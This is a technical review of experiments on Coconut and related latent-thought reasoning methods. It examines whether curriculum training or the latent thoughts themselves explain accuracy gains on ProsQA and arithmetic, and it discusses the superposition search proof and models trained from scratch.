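On ProsQA, Coconut scores 20 points higher than a No-CoT model, but it does almost as well with its latent thoughts removed. Most of that lead must therefore come from training. Control models in the original Coconut paper had already provided strong evidence against Premise 5, that the lead comes from steps the model takes while answering.

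### The original controls

Coconut adds two things to No-CoT training: latent thoughts and a curriculum, the sequence of stages that deletes the written steps one by one. Hao and colleagues also trained models with only one of the two. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Curriculum | Latent thoughts | ProsQA | PrOntoQA | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-CoT | No | No | 76.7 | 93.8 | 16.5 |
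| Coconut without curriculum | No | Yes | 76.1 | 52.4 | 14.4 |
| Coconut without thoughts | Yes | No | 95.5 | 99.9 | 21.6 |
| Coconut | Yes | Yes | 97.0 | 99.8 | 34.1 |

The curriculum and latent thoughts together raise accuracy on ProsQA by 20.3 points. The curriculum alone raises it by 18.8 points, and latent thoughts alone do not improve it. Adding latent thoughts to the curriculum therefore adds 1.5 points, or seven to eight questions out of 500. On arithmetic, the two together add 17.6 points and the curriculum alone adds only 5.1, so most of the gain there requires both.

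Pause-as-thought, which keeps the curriculum but doesn't feed hidden states back, scored 96.6% on ProsQA and 24.1% on arithmetic. Feeding them back therefore adds 0.4 points on ProsQA and 10 on arithmetic. A model with no thought positions had the highest ProsQA score in the comparison, 98.2%. It was trained with iCoT, an earlier method by Deng, Choi and Shieber that deletes the written solution token by token until only the answer remains.

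Hao and colleagues concluded from these scores that "computational capacity may not be the bottleneck" on the two logic benchmarks. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their explanation of the 97% score, which is that the model uses latent thoughts to keep branches open in a breadth-first search. A model without latent thoughts can't search this way, yet it scores 95.5%.

The scores seem reproducible. Zhang and colleagues reran the original code and got 96.3% for Coconut and 77.7% for CoT. They did not rerun the controls, but Aswal and colleagues report 95.4% for pause-as-thought, which is close to the original figure.

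### What the curriculum teaches

Training on written solutions is not enough to produce the gain. The CoT model trains on the same solutions and scores 77.5%. CODI also trains on them, but without removing steps in stages, and its GPT-2 versions score 80% to 82% across studies. When left intact, GPT-2 models fine-tuned with gradual removal of the written steps score 93% to 99%. Those fine-tuned in other ways mostly score 75% to 82%, although one CoT model reached 85.3%.

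The question about Tom suggests why gradual removal might help. Without latent thoughts, the stages would look like this:

1. The model reads the question and has to begin with "Every terpus is a brimpus". It must choose terpus over dumpus without writing that choice down.
2. It has to begin with "Every brimpus is a lempus", so it must also find brimpus internally.
3. It has to give the answer immediately.

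Each stage of the curriculum makes the model do one more inference step internally. A No-CoT model has to learn the whole route at once, and the training answers give it very little information. Each answer is a choice between two equally likely options, which carries one bit, so 17,886 answers carry at most 17,886 bits. The curriculum also gives the model the names of the concepts along the route.

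This explanation is plausible but untested. The intermediate stages might instead teach a better surface cue, which would fit Coconut's failure on most of Jin and colleagues' edited questions. Testing the model trained without latent thoughts on those questions would help determine what the curriculum teaches.

Longer training is another possible cause. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments, Coconut on GPT-2 trained for 50 passes through the ProsQA data, while the CoT and No-CoT models trained for 25. More passes are probably not enough by themselves, since Hao and colleagues' schedule also has 50 passes and their version without the curriculum reached only 76.1% accuracy.

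### One model with three ways of answering

Dilgren and Wiegreffe controlled for training more directly, with the models that can answer directly, after written steps or after latent thoughts. For the Coconut version, they minimised the sum of three losses:

L = αL(latent) + βL(written) + γL(direct)

All three weights were 1. Special markers after the question set which mode the model uses. The CODI version has a fourth term that aligns its latent and written modes.

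The table shows accuracy with latent thoughts minus accuracy with direct answering, in percentage points. It compares separately trained models with the two modes of a single model.

| Method | ProsQA: separate models | ProsQA: one model | Arithmetic: separate models | Arithmetic: one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.0 | 0.0 | 16.3 | −0.3 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 5.6 | 0.2 | 25.4 | 5.9 |
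| Coconut, Llama | 9.8 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| CODI, Llama | 11.2 | −0.4 | 25.9 | −2.4 |

When training is held equal, latent thoughts give no real advantage over direct answering on ProsQA. The gap closed mainly because direct answering improved. For GPT-2 with Coconut, direct-answer accuracy rose from 76.0% to 94.2%, while latent accuracy fell from 98.0% to 94.2%.

The results in the arithmetic columns are harder to interpret. Most of the advantage disappears there too, although ordinary latent models clearly need their latent thoughts for arithmetic. Learning three modes at once seems to have damaged the latent mode, since Coconut's latent accuracy on GPT-2 fell from 33.1% to 22.1%. The loss of most of the advantage in these models therefore doesn't show that latent thoughts are useless in a model trained only on them.

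The CODI version of GPT-2 answers only 79.8% of ProsQA questions correctly in direct mode. It was trained on the same written solutions as the Coconut version but without the stages, so its low score is further evidence that the stages matter.

### Why the loss permits a bypass

Suppose *x* is the question, h₁ to h_k are the latent thoughts, and *y* is the text that follows them. Coconut's loss is then

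L = −Σ log p(yⱼ | x, h₁, …, h_k, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

The question appears in every term, and the model computes every latent thought from the question alone. The thoughts therefore can't contain any information about the answer that the question lacks. In the notation of information theory, where H(y|x) is the uncertainty about *y* once *x* is known,

H(y | x, h₁, …, h_k) = H(y | x)

The facts in a ProsQA question determine which option is right, so a network that ignores its latent thoughts can in principle reach the same minimum loss of zero on the final answer as one that searches with them. Latent thoughts can help only by giving the network more computation. If it can already find the answer without that computation, the loss does not favour using them.

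The order in which a network learns could make it more likely to bypass its latent thoughts. When the model gives the right token a probability of *p*, the training signal at the output is proportional to 1 − *p*, so it is 50 times weaker at 99% than at 50%. If the network first learns to answer directly from the question, a route through the latent thoughts that develops more slowly will receive little training signal. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that gradients stayed sizeable throughout fine-tuning, but they measured whole groups of weights, which doesn't separate the two routes.

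Zou and colleagues instead attribute Coconut's 97% to an ability to explore. They argue that the curriculum is mathematically necessary because without it the model's latent states don't match those of valid reasoning. The low scores without a curriculum fit this account. But on ProsQA the curriculum helps nearly as much when there are no latent states to match, and their paper's table of original results leaves out the controls that show this.

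The proof also assumes that each training stage compresses the deleted steps into a latent thought. But Coconut never receives those steps as input, so its latent thoughts can contain only what it computes from the question.

### Whether closer supervision prevents it

Cui and colleagues argue that models bypass their latent thoughts because training constrains those thoughts too weakly. They class Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised, since neither sets targets for individual latent thoughts. SIM-CoT and CoLaR, which they class as strongly supervised, do. SIM-CoT requires a decoder to reconstruct a written step from each thought. In these experiments, CoLaR requires each thought to match the average representation of five consecutive tokens of the written solution.

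Such targets control what the thoughts contain, but not whether the answer depends on them. A SIM-CoT model could store "every terpus is a brimpus" in a latent thought and still work out the answer, lempus, from the question without using that thought. Aswal and colleagues make the related point that forcing a model to depend more on its thoughts doesn't show that those thoughts carry out faithful reasoning.

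Cui and colleagues' noise test gives mixed support to the claim. The results for Llama, in per cent, are:

| Method | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, noise | ProsQA | ProsQA, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0 | 20.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| CODI | 55.6 | 27.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0 | 10.1 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| CoLaR | 25.2 | 3.3 | 98.2 | 60.9 |

Comparing CODI with SIM-CoT is the most informative, because the SIM-CoT model here is CODI with the reconstruction loss added. On arithmetic, the two are equally accurate without noise, but SIM-CoT loses much more accuracy with noise, so closer supervision seems to make it rely more on its thoughts. On ProsQA, however, SIM-CoT still scores 97.6% with noise, so it hardly depends on its thoughts there, even though the steps can be reconstructed from them.

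CoLaR fits the claim on both benchmarks, but it differs from the other methods in more than its supervision. For example, it normally varies the number of latent thoughts from question to question. Its results also show that dependence on reasoning steps can come with lower accuracy. CoLaR scored 25.2% on arithmetic, below the 30.1% that Dilgren and Wiegreffe's No-CoT Llama scored with no reasoning steps.

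Cui and colleagues also propose a trade-off, in which closer supervision reduces bypass but leaves latent thoughts less able to represent several possibilities. They had each model answer every arithmetic problem 100 times and counted the different answers. On GPT-2, a modified version of Coconut averaged 15.8 different answers per problem, SIM-CoT 13.6, CODI 13.0 and CoLaR 3.2. On Llama, Coconut averaged 10.0, CoLaR 7.6, SIM-CoT 7.5 and CODI 6.4. Only the GPT-2 result for CoLaR clearly supports the trade-off, and CODI has the least variety on Llama even though it is weakly supervised.

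### Changing what the model has to predict

Cui and colleagues had more success when they changed Coconut's training targets. One change reuses data from earlier stages. At stage *k*, the share of examples from each stage *i* up to *k* is proportional to *i* + 1. At stage 3, for instance, 10% of the examples have no latent thoughts, 20% have one, 30% have two and 40% have three. This keeps the model from forgetting how to continue a partly finished solution, and it raised GPT-2's arithmetic accuracy from 34.1% to 41.1%.

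The other change is that, in the early stages, the model has to predict only the next written step after the latent thoughts, instead of all the remaining steps and the answer. For the question about Tom with one latent thought, the target would be "Every terpus is a brimpus", without the answer, lempus. Cui and colleagues wanted to stop the model from constantly practising a direct mapping from question to answer.

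They tested both changes on ProsQA, with these results in per cent:

| Training | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Coconut | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Reused data | 97.4 | 94.8 |
| Next step only | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Both changes | 93.6 | 4.4 |

Combining the two changes lowers ordinary accuracy by 4.2 points, and training on the next step only produces the same drop by itself. Under noise, the model with both changes collapses, while either change alone has little effect. Reusing data alone likely has little effect because every example still contains the answer. The effect of training on the next step alone likely doesn't last, because the final stage asks only for the answer and can overwrite what the model learned earlier. With both changes, the model has to keep giving different outputs after different numbers of latent thoughts.

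Cui and colleagues conclude that the two changes together effectively eliminate shortcut reliance. The result does show that the output now depends on the latent thoughts. But 4.4% is far below chance, so the noise may have disrupted the model's ability to output an answer rather than its reasoning. The same may be true of the CoT model, which scored 0% under the same noise. For instance, the model might write another reasoning step where it should give an answer. Comparing the probabilities of the two options would show whether the noise destroyed the information about which option is correct or only stopped the model from answering at the right point.

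### A proof that latent thoughts can search

Fine-tuned Coconut doesn't need a latent search, but Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that such a search is possible for graph reachability, which is essentially ProsQA without the English sentences. The task is to determine which of two candidate nodes can be reached from a starting node in a network of one-way links.

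Their theorem states that a two-layer transformer can solve every such problem up to a fixed size with *D* latent thoughts, where *D* is the greatest distance between any two connected nodes. The proof constructs a transformer whose latent thought after *c* steps is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v, summed over all nodes v in V_c

Here V_c is the set of nodes within *c* links of the start, |V_c| is its size and u_v is the embedding of node *v*. This is a superposition, a single vector that represents several nodes at once. For the question about Tom, it would develop as follows:

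| Latent thoughts | Nodes added | Weight of every node so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tom | 1.00 |
| 1 | terpus, dumpus | 0.58 |
| 2 | fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus | 0.38 |
| 3 | yerpus, lempus | 0.33 |

After three thoughts, lempus has a weight of 0.33 and scrompus has none. The transformer gets from one row to the next in three operations:

1. The first layer collects the start and end of each link at one position, so that "terpus" and "brimpus" are together.
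2. The second layer compares the current thought with the start of every link. Where they match, it adds the end of the link to the thought.
3. A feed-forward network removes very small weights, which are noise, and makes the remaining ones equal.

When the model has to answer, it compares the weights of the two candidates and picks the larger.

This is a true breadth-first search that follows every branch at once. For a fixed-depth transformer that writes out its steps, the best known method needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes. But Zhu and colleagues did not prove that written reasoning needs that many, and they leave the question to future work.

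The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Its construction gives every node an embedding at right angles to all the others, so the vectors must have at least as many dimensions as there are possible nodes. The theorem also doesn't rule out that a model can solve small graphs without latent thoughts, as a 12-layer GPT-2 might do with ProsQA.

Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer Coconut model from scratch on ProsQA questions with three or four steps, using a separate token for each concept. The model was almost always right, while two-layer CoT and No-CoT models scored about 75% and a 12-layer CoT model scored 83%. Its latent thoughts were more similar to the embeddings of reachable nodes than to those of unreachable ones. By the fourth step, links on the benchmark's solution path received an attention score of 2.23, compared with 0.61 for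 links from all the nodes on the edge of the search and 0.12 for links from unreachable nodes. The model was therefore searching, but it gave more weight to the correct path than to other branches.

In another version, the training target at each stage was a random node at the right distance from the start. This version performed just as well and learned similar latent thoughts. That is less surprising given that the best prediction for a randomly chosen node assigns equal probability to every candidate.

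*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers a theory of why the ordinary version also represents several nodes at once. In a simplified two-layer model, how strongly a latent thought selects matching links stays bounded during training. The model therefore keeps exploring several branches instead of putting nearly all its weight on one.

### Models trained from scratch

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used a similar setup to test whether such models need their latent thoughts. In one run, a two-layer model scored 94.5% with latent thoughts and 13.8% without them. Fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 99.0% either way.

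The 13.8% figure overstates how much the model reasons in its latent thoughts, because this version of Coconut trains a model to name the *i*-th node of the solution after *i* thoughts. In the question about Tom, the correct output is terpus after one thought, brimpus after two and lempus after three. Removing the thoughts therefore changes both which node the model should name and how much computation it can do. A model that followed its training perfectly could score close to zero without thoughts, since the correct output would not be the final answer. A fairer test would keep the same number of thoughts but replace their content with that of thoughts from another question.

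Training teaches the output layer to predict a concept at each step, so a model that cannot distinguish the right concept from other plausible ones will spread its probability over them. This could explain why, when researchers decode these models' thoughts at the intermediate steps, the correct next concept and its wrong neighbours share most of the probability. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues instead take this as a sign of superposition.

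They repeated the experiment with three random starting points per model. They also varied depth and width, the number of dimensions in the hidden states. In one series, all models were 768 dimensions wide. In the other, deeper models were narrower, so that each had about 15 million weights. The table gives average accuracies in per cent:

| Layers | Width 768: with thoughts | Width 768: without | Narrower width | Narrower: with thoughts | Narrower: without |
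|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0 | 30.9 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 96.9 | 33.2 | 544 | 91.8 | 39.7 |
| 8 | 83.4 | 67.9 | 384 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| 12 | 71.7 | 54.4 | 320 | 72.4 | 70.0 |

The shallow models depend heavily on their latent thoughts. The gap in accuracy with and without them is much smaller at 8 and 12 layers, where the network has more layers to compute the answer as it processes the question. These are averages, however, and individual runs differ widely. One of the four-layer models still scored 61.8% without latent thoughts.

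Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude from the narrower models that width matters much more than depth. But the 8- and 12-layer models do no better at the full width of 768, so narrowness can't explain their lower accuracy. Deep models may be harder to train from scratch on this task.

A series of models with the same depth gives better evidence that width matters. Two-layer models scored 64.9% at width 64, 75.4% at 256, 91.6% at 384 and 96.7% at 768. Deepening the width-64 model to 12 layers raised its accuracy only to 68.3%. This fits the theorem, since a superposition needs enough dimensions to keep the nodes apart. The narrow models also scored about the same with and without latent thoughts. They seem to have learned to name one of the options however many thoughts they are given, so the problem with the removal test doesn't apply to them, but they also make little use of their thoughts.

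Unlike these models, fine-tuned GPT-2 doesn't use latent thoughts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suspect this is because pretraining rewards a model for committing to a single next word. When they gave Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model, equal mixtures of random tokens, its predictions became much more concentrated in the last layers. This tendency grew gradually over pretraining. In a copy with random weights, the predictions stayed spread out. These results are only indirect evidence about Coconut, because random mixtures are very different from latent thoughts that a model has learned to produce.

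The two kinds of model also differ in their training targets. At every stage, fine-tuned Coconut is trained to produce all the remaining text, including the answer, while the models trained from scratch are trained to produce one node, determined by the number of thoughts. This difference seems to matter, because Cui and colleagues' modified Coconut uses a pretrained GPT-2 with a target similar to the small models', and its output does depend on its latent thoughts. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on the same target as the small models would separate the effect of pretraining from that of the target.
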